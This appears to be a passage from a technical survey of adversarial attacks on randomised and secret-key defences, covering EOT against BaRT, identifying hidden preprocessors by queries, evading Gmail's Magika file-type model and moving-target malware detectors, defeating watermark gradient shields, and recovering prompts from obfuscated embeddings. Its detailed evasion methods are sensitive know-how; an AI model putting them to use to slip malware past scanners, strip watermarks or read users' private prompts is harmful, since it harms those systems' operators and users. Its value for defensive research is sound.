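The newest of these designs, which Iijima and colleagues published in February 2024, keeps the ensemble of four keyed transformers but randomly chooses, for each query, whether to average three of their outputs or all four. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under Square Attack from 1.54% to 76.50%, and accuracy under the full AutoAttack suite was 76.29%. Adding a fifth network improved the results further.

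Iijima and colleagues rank the keyed ensemble, at 76%, above the best adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust accuracy. But the gradient attacks in AutoAttack have full access to the leaderboard models and don't have the ensemble's keys. The ensemble's accuracy under each of these attacks was slightly higher than on clean images, so the 76% almost entirely reflects its resistance to Square Attack.

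Square Attack decides whether to keep a change by comparing the system's latest answer with an earlier one. If the two answers come from different sets of networks, the attack may keep a useless change or reject a good one. With four networks, however, only five sets are possible: all four, or any three. An attacker could send each candidate image several times and average the answers, which would remove most of the noise but take more queries. The averaged scores would be close to those of the fixed ensemble, which Square Attack had already reduced to 1.54%.

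## Randomised transforms whose distribution the attacker knows

Iijima and colleagues' random ensemble chooses among five sets of networks, but other defences draw from trillions of possible transforms. An attacker who has the weights and knows how the defender draws the transforms (knowledge level 2) cannot predict the next draw, but can look for a single perturbation that works on most of the possible transforms.

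### One perturbation for many draws

EOT finds such a perturbation by following the average gradient over sampled transforms. Its success depends on how much the gradients for different draws have in common. Suppose that every draw's gradient has length 1, and that the cosine between the gradients for two separate draws averages $\rho$. In the linear model under $\ell_2$, an attacker who averages $n$ sampled gradients and then faces a fresh draw keeps a share of about

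$$r_n\approx\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}\;\longrightarrow\;\sqrt{\rho}\quad\text{as } n\to\infty.$$

Averaging helps because the components on which the draws disagree cancel out, so the attacker uses less of the budget on directions that work against only one draw. An attacker who knew the exact draw would keep a share of 1.

| Average cosine between two draws | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples | Limit |
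|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

A broader family of transforms usually has a lower $\rho$, which lowers the limit and increases the number of samples the attacker needs to approach it. Reaching 70% of the limit takes about $1/\rho$ samples.

The limit is higher if the defender also averages over draws. Many randomised defences run each image through several draws and combine the answers, because a single draw misclassifies too many clean images. With enough draws, the system's gradient approaches the average gradient, and an attacker who knows the distribution can keep nearly all of the attack's effect.

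### The Barrage of Random Transforms

*Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) combines many individually weak image transformations into one defence, BaRT. For each image, the system randomly picks a set of transformations, their order and their settings. The 25 types available include JPEG compression, swirling, added noise and colour changes. Choosing ten of them in random order allows about 12 trillion sequences, not counting variations in the settings.

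Raff and colleagues reported that BaRT's accuracy under attack on ImageNet was up to 24 times that of previous work. A post on NVIDIA's developer site gives its top-5 accuracy under attack as 57.1%, the share of images for which the right label was among the network's five best guesses. Attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label never succeeded when BaRT applied ten transforms. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that the original tests included an attack combining EOT with BPDA, but none that relied on queries or surrogates.

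In the tests, the attacker knew the right distribution but had poor gradients. Some of BaRT's transforms have no usable gradient, so Raff and colleagues trained a small network to imitate each transform and used the network's gradient instead. They did this even for most of the transforms that could be differentiated directly. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) rebuilt BaRT and compared this attack with alternatives. It counts each kind of noise as a separate transform type, so its totals differ from the original 25. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, under 40 steps of PGD with EOT at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255.

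| How the attack differentiated the transforms | BaRT with 26 types | BaRT with the 21 differentiable types |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Mostly through trained imitations (BPDA) | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| As if each transform did nothing | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exactly, wherever possible | 25.24% | 26.06% |

Using the trained imitations worked worse than using none. One reason is that each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, while cropping and rescaling a 224-pixel-wide image can move a pixel much further. The networks had also trained on untransformed images, but in the attack they received images that earlier transforms had already altered. In a chain of ten transforms, one bad imitation can ruin the whole gradient.

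### A better attack with the same knowledge

To test whether BaRT failed only because its designers chose the wrong transforms, Sitawarin and colleagues ran an automated search for the most robust settings they could find, using only differentiable transforms. Their Imagenette version applies up to 14 of 18 transform types at a time and averages the network's predicted probabilities over 20 draws. They attacked the resulting defences in three ways, with a budget of 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

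| Attack | Accuracy on Imagenette | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.04% | 81.12% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.46% | 61.13% |
| Standard EOT | 70.79% | 33.83% |
| New attack | 6.34% | 29.91% |

All three attackers knew the distribution and had exact gradients. The new attack did better mainly because its gradient estimates varied less from sample to sample and it made better use of noisy ones. Standard EOT computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses. The new attack averages the network's raw outputs first, then measures the gap between the highest-scoring wrong class and the right one. It also gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, because these gradients agree more across draws. It uses momentum, a running total of past gradients, so earlier draws still influence the current step. The attack left 51% accuracy on Imagenette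 without momentum and 23% with the improved momentum alone.

Extra samples were no substitute for these changes. In 200-step attacks, increasing the samples per step from 5 to 20 did not help standard EOT, which left 74.81% accuracy with 5 and 76.06% with 20. The same increase did help an attack with the new loss and the shortcut weighting, whose result improved from 66.93% to 59.61%. Sitawarin and colleagues explain the role of variance with a standard result for smooth, convex problems, in which the error after $T$ steps is of order

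$$\frac{1}{T}+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradient estimate. Once the second term dominates, halving $\sigma$ is worth four times as many steps. An attack on a neural network is not a convex problem, so the formula is only a guide. In practice, the new attack needed more than 1,000 steps before its results levelled off. With ten samples per step, that is over 10,000 gradient calculations per image, so the randomness made the attack expensive without preventing it.

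AutoAttack did badly because it usually stops attacking an image after one misclassification, which may be due to a lucky draw. This result casts further doubt on the 76% that Iijima and colleagues reported for their random ensemble, which they also measured with AutoAttack.

Combining different kinds of transform gave the defence some protection. When Sitawarin and colleagues used only one group of transforms at a time, accuracy under attack was 8.35% for added noise, 3.56% for lossy compression and under 1% for each of the other five groups. On CIFAR-10, applying more transforms generally increased robustness but reduced clean accuracy. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) counts BaRT among the few defences that have held up against tailored attacks, and cites 29% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ordinary adversarial training does better, reaching 45%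 to 47% in Sitawarin and colleagues' tests. Combining their random transforms with adversarial training gave 41.30% on CIFAR-10 but only 8.68% on Imagenette.

### Why training removes the protection

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that attackers often don't need EOT. They repeated published attacks on five randomised defences, but took one sample per step and adjusted the number and size of the steps. Every attack succeeded on at least 96% of images. For the defence that randomly rescales and pads its input, their attack succeeded on every image with 200 gradient calculations per image, where the original had used 30,000. PGD uses a new random draw at each step, so it averages over draws as it goes.

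EOT did help when there was more randomness. Gao and colleagues added strong Gaussian noise to ImageNet images and ran attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label, using 1,000 gradient calculations per image. The attack succeeded on 40.3% of images when it took 100 steps with ten samples per step, compared with 34.8% when it took 1,000 steps with one sample per step.

With more randomness, a network not trained on the transforms also makes too many mistakes on clean images. The usual remedy is to train it on transformed images until its answers hardly depend on which transform is drawn. If the network $F$ becomes fully invariant, so that $F(t(x))=F(x)$ for every transform $t$ in the family, the defended system behaves exactly like the undefended one, and an attacker at level 0 could ignore the transform and succeed just as often.

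Gao and colleagues prove a version of this trade-off in a small example. Each input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the classifier uses the sign to predict the class. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The table gives the results of their formulas for $\sigma=1$ and an attacker who can shift the input by 0.5.

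| System | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | All inputs correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift, same classifier | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, retrained classifier | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, with a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as in the third column. The random shift seems to help on this measure until retraining and voting cancel the gain. The defence never helps on the measure in the last column, which also counts inputs the model got wrong before any attack.

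They also tested real networks on Imagenette, with up to six of BaRT's transforms. Training on the transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, and attack success rose to nearly 100%. Networks defended by Gaussian noise showed the same pattern, although some protection remained.

Sitawarin and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their CIFAR-10 defence reduced clean accuracy by 14 percentage points compared with an ordinary network and kept 29.91% accuracy under attack. Their Imagenette defence reduced clean accuracy by only 6 points and kept 6.34% accuracy under attack. Results from two datasets with different attack budgets cannot establish the trade-off, but they suggest that much of the remaining robustness came from imperfect invariance.

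### A prior over secret bits

An attacker can also average over possible values of a fixed secret. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) tested this against their own detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection*. The detector only flags attacked images and does not try to classify them correctly.

The detector converts each pixel value to an integer and rounds it down or up to the nearest prime, depending on a secret bit for that position. With two decimal places, for example, 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 if the bit is 0 and 0.41 if it is 1. A CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072 bits. The detector then compares the image's neighbours among these rounded images with its neighbours in an ordinary network's feature space. An attack should disturb the two sets of neighbours differently, so a small classifier checks for a mismatch.

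The attacker knows the whole system except the bit vector $b$, and represents it by a mixture prior,

$$p(b)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal M|}\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\prod_{j}\mathrm{Bernoulli}(b_j;p_m).$$

Each component assumes a different probability $p_m$ that a bit is 1, such as 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, because the attacker does not know how the defender generated the bits. The attacker then runs PGD on

$$\ell(f(x),y)-\lambda\,\mathbb E_{b\sim p(b)}\big[C(x,x_0;b)\big].$$

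The first term rewards fooling the classifier, which does not depend on the secret. The second term penalises changes from the clean image $x_0$ in both the ordinary and rounded features, averaged over sampled bit vectors.

On CIFAR-10, the detector's accuracy was 97% to 98% against standard gradient attacks. Kaul and colleagues report detection of 84% to 90% against the attack with the prior, across CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images. If both figures measure the same thing, the error rate rose from 2–3% to 10–16%.

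Kaul and colleagues do not test an attacker who knows some or all of the bits, so it is unclear how much of the remaining protection comes from the secret. Without a test in which the attacker knows every bit, nobody can tell whether the attack failed because the bits were unknown or because the attack was weak. They also do not test an attacker who submits images and sees which ones the detector flags, although a fixed bit vector would let that attacker learn from every reply.

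The attack may be weak. It penalises distance from the clean image, not the mismatch that the detector measures. Rounding to primes also has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, and the description of the attack does not mention a substitute gradient. Without one, the penalty on the rounded features would give PGD no gradient, and the prior would have no effect on the perturbation.

Knowing the exact bits may help an attacker very little in any case. With four decimal places, neighbouring primes are at most 36 apart, so a bit changes a pixel by less than one of the 255 brightness steps. With eight, it changes a pixel by at most about two millionths of the brightness range. At the finer resolutions, an attacker who guessed every bit at random would therefore have almost the right rounded image. Detection accuracy nevertheless stayed at about 95% to 96% for every resolution from three to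 eight decimal places.

### The value of a correct prior and the cost of a wrong one

For defences that combine many draws, knowing the correct distribution can help an attacker almost as much as knowing the exact draws. Sitawarin and colleagues' attack left 6.34% accuracy on Imagenette, so an attacker who also knew all 20 draws in advance could reduce accuracy by at most 6.34 percentage points more. On CIFAR-10 the possible further reduction is larger, up to 29.91 points, although a better level 2 attack might achieve some of it.

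Averaging over the correct distribution of keys can barely help against a fixed transform. For example, EOT over 30 invented keys hardly ever beat AprilPyone and Kiya's block shuffling. Gradients through two unrelated permutations have little in common, so $\rho$ is close to zero and the average gradient is almost useless.

If the attacker assumes the wrong distribution, an $\ell_2$ attack on the linear model keeps only a fraction of the effect it would have with the correct one. That fraction is the cosine between the average gradients under the two distributions. Suppose the defender in the earlier secret-rotation example now draws the angle uniformly between −60° and 60°.

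| Centre of the attacker's assumed range | Average share of the exact draw's effect |
|---|---|
| 0° (correct) | 0.83 |
| 30° | 0.72 |
| 60° | 0.41 |
| 90° | 0 |

If an attacker knows the centre of the distribution but wrongly assumes a range of 20° or 100° either side, the attack is just as effective given enough samples, because the average gradient still points in the same direction. Errors in the assumed spread can therefore be harmless, although the attack can fail if the assumed centre is wrong.

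A slightly wrong distribution can help the attacker if it makes the gradient less noisy. Sitawarin and colleagues changed standard EOT so that all the samples in a step shared one random order of transforms, although the defender draws a new order every time. This biased each step's gradient but reduced its variance, and accuracy under attack fell from 70.79% to 51.44%.

Gao and colleagues accept that random transforms make attacks harder for an attacker who knows little about the transforms and can make few queries. They add that this attacker may still be able to infer the transforms and compute the average locally, unless the defender changes the distribution over time. By the cosine rule, such a change would help only if it altered the direction of the average gradient. Varying only the strength of symmetric noise might not change that direction.

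## Unknown preprocessing in complete classification systems

Designers built the transforms discussed so far to frustrate attackers, but most deployed image classifiers also apply transforms that nobody intended as a defence. They crop a photograph to a square, resize it to fit the network, and perhaps round or compress its pixel values. An outsider usually does not know these steps. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2023) measures how much this ignorance reduces an attack's success and how quickly an attacker can learn the steps by querying the classifier.

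### The cost of ignoring a crop or a resize

The target was a public ResNet-18 that classifies ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. The attacker can submit any image but receives only a label. Sitawarin and colleagues used four label-only attacks: Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump and QEBA. Such an attack typically starts from an image with the wrong label and moves along the decision boundary towards the original photograph, using the labels of nearby images to choose a direction. Each attack had 5,000 queries per image. The score is the average $\ell_2$ length of the final perturbation over 1,000 images, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

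In the main example, the average distortion was 3.7 against the network alone and 28.5 when the system first shrank a 1024 × 1024 image to 224 × 224. The 28.5 was measured with HopSkipJump's default settings, and tuning reduced it to 16.5. The table gives tuned HopSkipJump results, counting any wrong label as a success.

| What the system does first | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
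|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6 | – |
| Crops 256 pixels to 224 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resizes 1024 to 224 by picking single pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resizes 1024 to 224 by bilinear averaging | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounds each value to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| Compresses to JPEG at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

Ignoring the crop raised the distortion by only about 8% to 16% across all the attacks, which is close to what the linear model predicts. If the perturbation is spread evenly over the image, the share of its length that falls inside the crop is 224/256, or 0.875, so the attacker needs 1.14 times the distortion. For the resize that picks single pixels and discards the rest, the same arithmetic predicts that the distortion rises by a factor of 1024/224, or 4.6, which matches the measured increase. For 512-pixel images, the predicted factor is 2.3 and the measured factor is 2.25.

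Sitawarin and colleagues ran QEBA with up to 50,000 queries per image, but the attacker unaware of the preprocessing never caught up with the aware one. The distortion levelled off after about 10,000 queries.

The table also shows separately how much protection comes from the transform and how much from the attacker's ignorance of it. Bilinear resizing averages several pixels into one, which dilutes any perturbation, so even an aware attacker needs 1.7 times the distortion that works on the bare network. An unaware attacker needs 4.2 times as much as an aware one. JPEG compression gives no protection against an aware attacker, who needs less distortion than against the bare network. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) warns that routine compression can greatly weaken black-box attacks, but the JPEG row suggests that this holds mainly for attackers who ignore the compression.

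### Why knowing the preprocessor restores the attack

An attacker who knows about a crop or resize can send images that are already 224 × 224 pixels. The preprocessor leaves them unchanged, so every query tests the network directly and none of the perturbation lands on discarded pixels. Once the attack has found a small adversarial image $z^{\text{adv}}$, the attacker looks for the smallest change to the original photograph $x$ that makes it shrink to $z^{\text{adv}}$. Resizing is a linear map $M$, so there is an exact formula:

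$$x^{\text{adv}}=x+M^{+}\big(z^{\text{adv}}-Mx\big).$$

Here $M^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $M$, which picks out the shortest of the many possible changes. This step takes no queries.

Rounding and compression need a different method because their outputs jump between discrete values. The attacker applies the preprocessor to each test image before sending it, so the queries test only changes that remain after preprocessing. The attacker then maps the estimated gradient back to the original pixels through a differentiable approximation of the preprocessor, much as in BPDA.

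Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that getting the preprocessor right matters more than using a stronger attack. This holds for the large resize, where the weakest aware attack needed a distortion of 5.8 and the best unaware one needed 16.5, but not for the small crop, where they needed 5.8 and 4.2. With JPEG at its highest quality, knowing the preprocessor did not help attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label. How much this knowledge helps depends on how much of the image the preprocessor discards.

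### Identifying the preprocessor through queries

The attacker can identify the preprocessor by guessing and checking. The attacker first finds two images that differ by one brightness step in one pixel but receive different labels. To do this, the attacker starts with any two images that have different labels and repeatedly mixes their pixels, keeping whichever mixture leaves the pair with different labels. This search takes about 40 queries. The final pair is so close to the decision boundary that a small disturbance will probably push both images onto the same side.

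Suppose the attacker then guesses that the system keeps only the central 224 × 224 pixels. The attacker alters the borders of both images, which should have no effect if the guess is right. If the guess is wrong and the changes reach the network, at least one label will probably change. The attacker repeats the test with new alterations until the chance of accepting a wrong guess is below 1%.

Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on models hosted on Hugging Face, a public repository that documents most models' preprocessing, so they could check their answers.

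| What the attacker had to identify | Average number of queries |
|---|---|
| A crop of any size | 52 |
| JPEG quality between 50 and 100 | 70 |
| A resize to any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 |
| A resize to one of seven common sizes | 49 |

Knowing which sizes are common (level 2 knowledge) reduced the number of queries needed to identify a resize by a factor of more than ten. The attack itself uses 5,000 queries per image, so even 632 queries to identify the preprocessor add only 13% to the queries needed to attack one image. The preprocessor stays the same across images and has to be identified only once, so the increase is about 0.1% for a hundred images.

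Laboratory tests of a bare model fix the attacker's knowledge at the start, whereas someone attacking a complete system can begin at level 0 and reach level 4 within a few hundred queries.

### Wrong and incomplete guesses

An attacker can learn from a wrong guess about a crop by altering the pixels outside the guessed crop. If the guess is too large, those pixels are also outside the real crop, so the labels stay the same. If it is too small, the labels tend to change. The attacker therefore learns which way to adjust the guess and can halve the range each time. A wrong guess about a resize doesn't show which way to adjust, so the attacker has to try the candidates one by one, as with the possible values of a seed.

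Sitawarin and colleagues did not run attacks with a wrong guess, but the arithmetic suggests that a small error in the crop size would waste little of the attacker's budget. An attacker who believed that the crop was 240 pixels wide instead of 224 would waste about 7%. A wrong resize size could be more serious, because the attacker would solve the last step for the wrong resize and the finished photograph might not shrink to the adversarial image, though one query would reveal the failure.

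Real systems often chain several preprocessors together. The attacker can identify them one at a time, treating the later steps as part of the classifier. However, knowing the whole chain helped less than knowing a single resize. In QEBA attacks aimed at a particular wrong label, knowing the preprocessing reduced the distortion from 90.5 to 19.4 for a single resize, but only from 122.4 to 97.9 for a resize, a crop and 8-bit rounding in sequence. With JPEG compression at quality 60 in place of the rounding, the distortion fell from 283.1 to 153.7.

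Guess-and-check also relies on the preprocessor discarding information. A secret permutation of pixels discards nothing, so every change to the image changes the preprocessor's output under the guessed key, and the attacker cannot begin the test. Brute-force search for the key remains impractical, but an attacker using HopSkipJump would not need to find the key. HopSkipJump draws its test directions uniformly from all possible directions and measures distortion in $\ell_2$, and reordering the pixels changes neither the distribution of directions nor the $\ell_2$ distances. The attack should therefore work exactly as well on a network with the secret permutation as on the same network without it.

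### Attackers who compute gradients

These results apply only in part to gradient attacks. A label-only attacker estimates the boundary or its gradient from queries that pass through the real preprocessor, so not knowing the preprocessor mostly makes the attack less efficient. An attacker who computes gradients through the wrong preprocessor repeats the same error at every step, with no feedback from the system to correct it.

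Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this second kind of attacker in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*. A face-recognition system first runs a detector that finds the face and crops the image around it, then a network that converts the crop into a list of numbers to compare with other faces. The attacker had the exact recognition network, ArcFace, but might assume the wrong detector. Croft and colleagues perturbed 3,000 celebrity photographs and counted an attack as successful if the system no longer matched the face. The table gives success rates for LowKey, an attack that follows the signs of the gradient, with three of the seven detectors.

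| Detector the attacker assumed | System uses MTCNN | System uses OpenCV | System uses CenterFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 66% | 94% |
| OpenCV | 94% | 100% | 92% |
| CenterFace | 58% | 22% | 100% |

Assuming the wrong detector lowered attack success by as much as 78 percentage points. Assuming MTCNN when the system used CenterFace lowered it by 6 points, while the opposite mistake lowered it by 42. In Croft and colleagues' comparison, the overlap between the two crops explained only 15% of the variation in this loss. Guessing the wrong resizing method made almost no difference.

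The attack regained much of its lost success when it averaged over possible preprocessors. Croft and colleagues changed the attack to average its loss function over five detectors' crops and four random resizings. Against OpenCV, LowKey's success rate rose from 66% to 90%. The attacker had level 2 knowledge, because the five detectors came from the same public software library as the target's detector.

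Even an attacker who knew the detector could lose part of the attack's effect, because the perturbation slightly shifted the detected face. LowKey computed its gradients with the crop held fixed. When the system detected the face again in the perturbed image, the similarity between the original and perturbed faces rose from −0.58 to −0.30, on a scale from −1 to 1 where lower is better for the attacker. If a transform depends on the image, knowing exactly how it acts on the original image is therefore not always enough.

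### Unknown byte offsets in Magika

Google publicly released Magika, a neural network that identifies file types, and also used it on Gmail attachments. Gmail sends each file to a malware scanner that specialises in its type, so a malicious file that Magika misidentifies may go to the wrong scanner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika with Gmail's permission. They suspected that Gmail ran the released version and confirmed this by sending several files and comparing the results, which gave them exact knowledge of the production model.

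Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The attack uses gradients to propose bytes to change, tries replacements, and keeps the best. When the attack used the exact model, changing ten bytes caused a misclassification in about 90% of cases on a test set of 1,130 files of 113 types.

Nasr and colleagues then tested the effect of Google keeping the production model private. When the target was the same design retrained from another random seed, ten-byte changes built on a single surrogate transferred only 35% of the time. Success thus fell from 90% to 35% without any secret transform, which makes 35% the baseline for any secret preprocessing.

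In the next test, the target read its three segments from positions shifted by up to a few hundred bytes, and the segment lengths could also vary. The attacker knew the general method but not the offsets. Transfer from a single surrogate fell significantly below the baseline. Some of the attacker's changes could now land on bytes the target never read, and others reached the network in a different position.

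This protection largely failed against an attacker with more computing power. Nasr and colleagues trained up to 4,096 surrogates with randomly chosen offsets and looked for changes that fooled all of them, which raised the success rate above 90%. They also considered an attacker who sends probe files with shifted contents, uses the replies to narrow down the offsets, and trains new surrogates on the likely ones. Probing reduced the number of surrogates needed, so the attacker could use more queries and less computation. A nearly correct offset is useful because most of the bytes still overlap. If a 512-byte segment is off by 200 bytes, the surrogate still reads 61% of the correct bytes.

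A larger perturbation also helps the attacker. A malicious file has to work but does not have to look unchanged, so the attacker can change more than ten bytes. Nasr and colleagues found that an attacker could compensate for having fewer surrogates by changing more bytes, and vice versa.

Google eventually adopted a transform that uses a secret key to scramble each 16-byte block with one round of AES, a standard cipher, before the network reads it. More rounds would have scrambled the data better but reduced the network's accuracy too much. An attacker who trained 512 surrogates with other keys needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Some of these successes may be ordinary classification errors, because changing enough bytes at random also fools the model. The cipher works better than hidden offsets against this attack, probably because surrogates can cover a few hundred possible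 shifts fairly densely, while a network trained with another key has learned a different scrambling. The test does not cover an attacker who has the key and weights, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough search using queries could also defeat the defence.

### Queries against moving targets

A defender can try to change the system before attackers learn enough from their queries. Moving-target defences switch between several models or regenerate them from time to time. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tested four of these defences, DeepMTD, Morphence, MTDeep and StratDef, on two collections of Android apps and one of Windows programs. The classifiers were small by current standards, and the attacks changed lists of program features instead of working programs, but few other tests follow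 an attacker who starts out unaware of the defence.

One attacker, who saw only the system's labels, sent it up to about 1,500 programs, trained four kinds of surrogate on those labels, and kept only the altered malware that evaded at least three surrogates. On the Android collections, these samples evaded the weakest defences about 96% of the time. On the Windows collection, where the attacker could add features but not remove them, the highest evasion rate was 42%. Both rates count only samples that had already evaded the surrogates, so they exclude failed attempts to build an attack.

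A simpler attack copied random features from harmless programs into the malware and checked the label after each change. It evaded the defences 69% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the collection, and most defences failed within 100 to 150 queries.

Another attacker had the system's training data but built surrogates without querying the system. Against the less static defences, these surrogates sometimes worked worse than surrogates trained on a few hundred or a thousand of the system's replies. Rashid and Such suggest that the replies reflected how the defence behaved, which the training data could not. The training data helped with the query attack by showing which features were most common in harmless programs. Average evasion rose to 85% and 91% on two collections, but fell from 90% to 80% on the third.

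Queries can also reveal how a moving target defence changes. Rashid and Such sent the same program 100 times to see whether the label changed. DeepMTD and MTDeep almost always returned the same label, so they hardly moved in practice. StratDef's labels varied, and it was often the hardest to evade with transfer attacks. Morphence regenerates its models after a set number of queries. Rashid and Such sent it one program 10,000 times, saw the label change and change back, and inferred that the limit was about 1,000 queries. An attacker who knows this limit can finish the attack before the models change, or collect all the training data for a surrogate from one generation of models.

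Rashid and Such therefore recommend that a defence not change solely in response to users' queries, and that designers assume its settings will leak. They also recommend watching for suspicious sequences of queries. This could make a hidden transform harder to learn, because Rashid and Such's repeated probes and Sitawarin and colleagues' guess-and-check method both send many identical or nearly identical inputs. It would not help against an attacker who works mostly offline, as Nasr and colleagues did with their thousands of surrogates.

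## Partial estimates of secret matrices in models

Some defences put the secret inside the model, as a matrix or permutation that acts on its weights, internal representations or gradients. An attacker's estimate of such a secret can be partly right, for example with the correct subspace but the wrong entries. Most of these defences are meant to protect a watermark, a prompt, a patient's identity or the weights themselves, rather than to prevent misclassification, so their success rates measure different things.

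### Reversing the sign of a shielded gradient

In *Decoder Gradient Shields*, An, Hua and colleagues (2026) protect hidden watermarks in generated images from removal. The owner of an image generator embeds a watermark in every output and lets anyone query a decoder that extracts it. The attacker trains a network to edit images until the decoder no longer finds the watermark. This training uses the gradient through the decoder, which An and colleagues assume the attacker can obtain directly.

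The simplest version of the defence alters the decoder's output. Let $W$ be the true watermark and $Z$ the one the decoder extracts. When the two are close, the system returns

$$Z^*=W+P(W-Z),$$

where $P$ is a secret positive definite matrix with small entries. The result still looks like $W$, but the attacker's gradient now points roughly the wrong way. If $v$ is the true gradient at the decoder's output, the attacker receives approximately $-Pv$.

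If $P$ were the identity matrix, reversing the sign of the returned gradient would recover the true gradient $v$ exactly. For any other positive definite $P$, the reversed gradient is $Pv$. The inequality $v^{\top}Pv>0$, which makes the returned gradient point the wrong way, also means that the reversed gradient is less than 90° from $v$.

The error that remains after reversing the sign can be quite small. In the sign-reversal tests, An and colleagues used diagonal matrices whose entries came from ranges such as $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$. If the entries are spread uniformly over such a range, the expected gradient alignment after reversal is about 0.90, an error of 25°, and the alignment can never fall below 0.57. An attacker who knows only that the sign is wrong would keep about 90% of the effect at the decoder's output, although the path back to the image may change the angle.

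For extra protection, An and colleagues make the entries of $P$ tiny, which shrinks the gradient and slows the attacker's training, and suggest drawing a new $P$ for every query. In their sign-reversal test, the defence held when the entries were between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ or smaller, but apparently not when they were between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$. Both ranges span a factor of ten, so the reversed gradient's direction should be equally accurate in each. The extra protection therefore came from the gradient's size, which an attacker could restore by multiplying the gradient by a constant, provided the decoder returns enough decimal places.

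If all the diagonal entries of $P$ come from the same distribution, the average $P$ is a multiple of the identity. After a sign reversal, the errors from drawing a new $P$ each time should then tend to cancel over many steps, as they do in EOT. This weakens the argument for redrawing $P$, which is that errors accumulate because the attacker cannot correct the direction at every step.

An and colleagues also tried to reconstruct $Z$ by assuming that $P$ was the identity, which failed. The entries of $P$ are around $10^{-5}$, so this guess has the wrong scale by a factor of tens of thousands. An attacker who knew the range of the entries (knowledge level 2) could divide $Z^*-W$ by the average entry. If the range spanned a factor of ten, the estimate of each pixel's deviation from the watermark would be between 0.18 and 1.82 times its true value. An and colleagues leave open whether better estimates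 of $Z$ could break the defence.

Two further versions avoid the reversible formula. They add a random perturbation, at right angles to the gradient, to the decoder's input or to one of its internal layers, so that the loss barely changes but the gradient gains an interfering term. Both versions resisted attackers who reversed the gradient's sign. However, An and colleagues' derivation shows that the true gradient is still present with its original sign, so reversal is the wrong attack. Averaging the gradients from repeated queries would be a better test. An and colleagues also exclude attackers who train a surrogate decoder and so don't need the real decoder's gradient.

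### A shared subspace in transformed prompts

In *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models* (Roopa and Roopa, 2026), the attacker wants to read a user's prompt. A language model begins by looking up each token (a word or part of a word) in a public table of vectors. Roopa and Roopa move this step to the user's computer, so the model's host never receives the text. They also alter the vectors before sending them to a hosted copy of Qwen3.8-27B, because anyone can turn an unaltered vector back into its token by finding the nearest entry in the table.

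The transform adds a displacement to each vector:

$$Z=E+\Delta.$$

Here $E$ is the original 5,120-dimensional vector, and a small trained network computes $\Delta$ from the whole prompt, so the same token gets different displacements in different contexts. But the network's last layer has only 1,024 inputs, so all the displacements lie in a subspace of at most 1,024 dimensions. $E$ is unchanged in the other 4,096 or more dimensions.

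An attacker can estimate this subspace by running the transform on chosen inputs and subtracting $E$ from the result. Roopa and Roopa took the 64 directions that accounted for most of the displacement, removed them from the intercepted vectors, and looked up the nearest table entry for each vector. This recovered all 2,794 content tokens in a test set of 96 prompts. Without removing those directions, the nearest entry was wrong for 59.7% of the tokens, and this error rate might have been mistaken for a measure of privacy.

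The attacker does not need to predict any particular displacement. Removing 64 of 5,120 directions shortens a typical vector by less than 1%, so the remainder still identifies the token. The attacker can also estimate the subspace from a different transform. Roopa and Roopa estimated it from one trained copy, attacked prompts protected by another, and recovered every content token in all 42 attacker–victim pairs. Keeping the victim's transform private would therefore not have stopped this attack.

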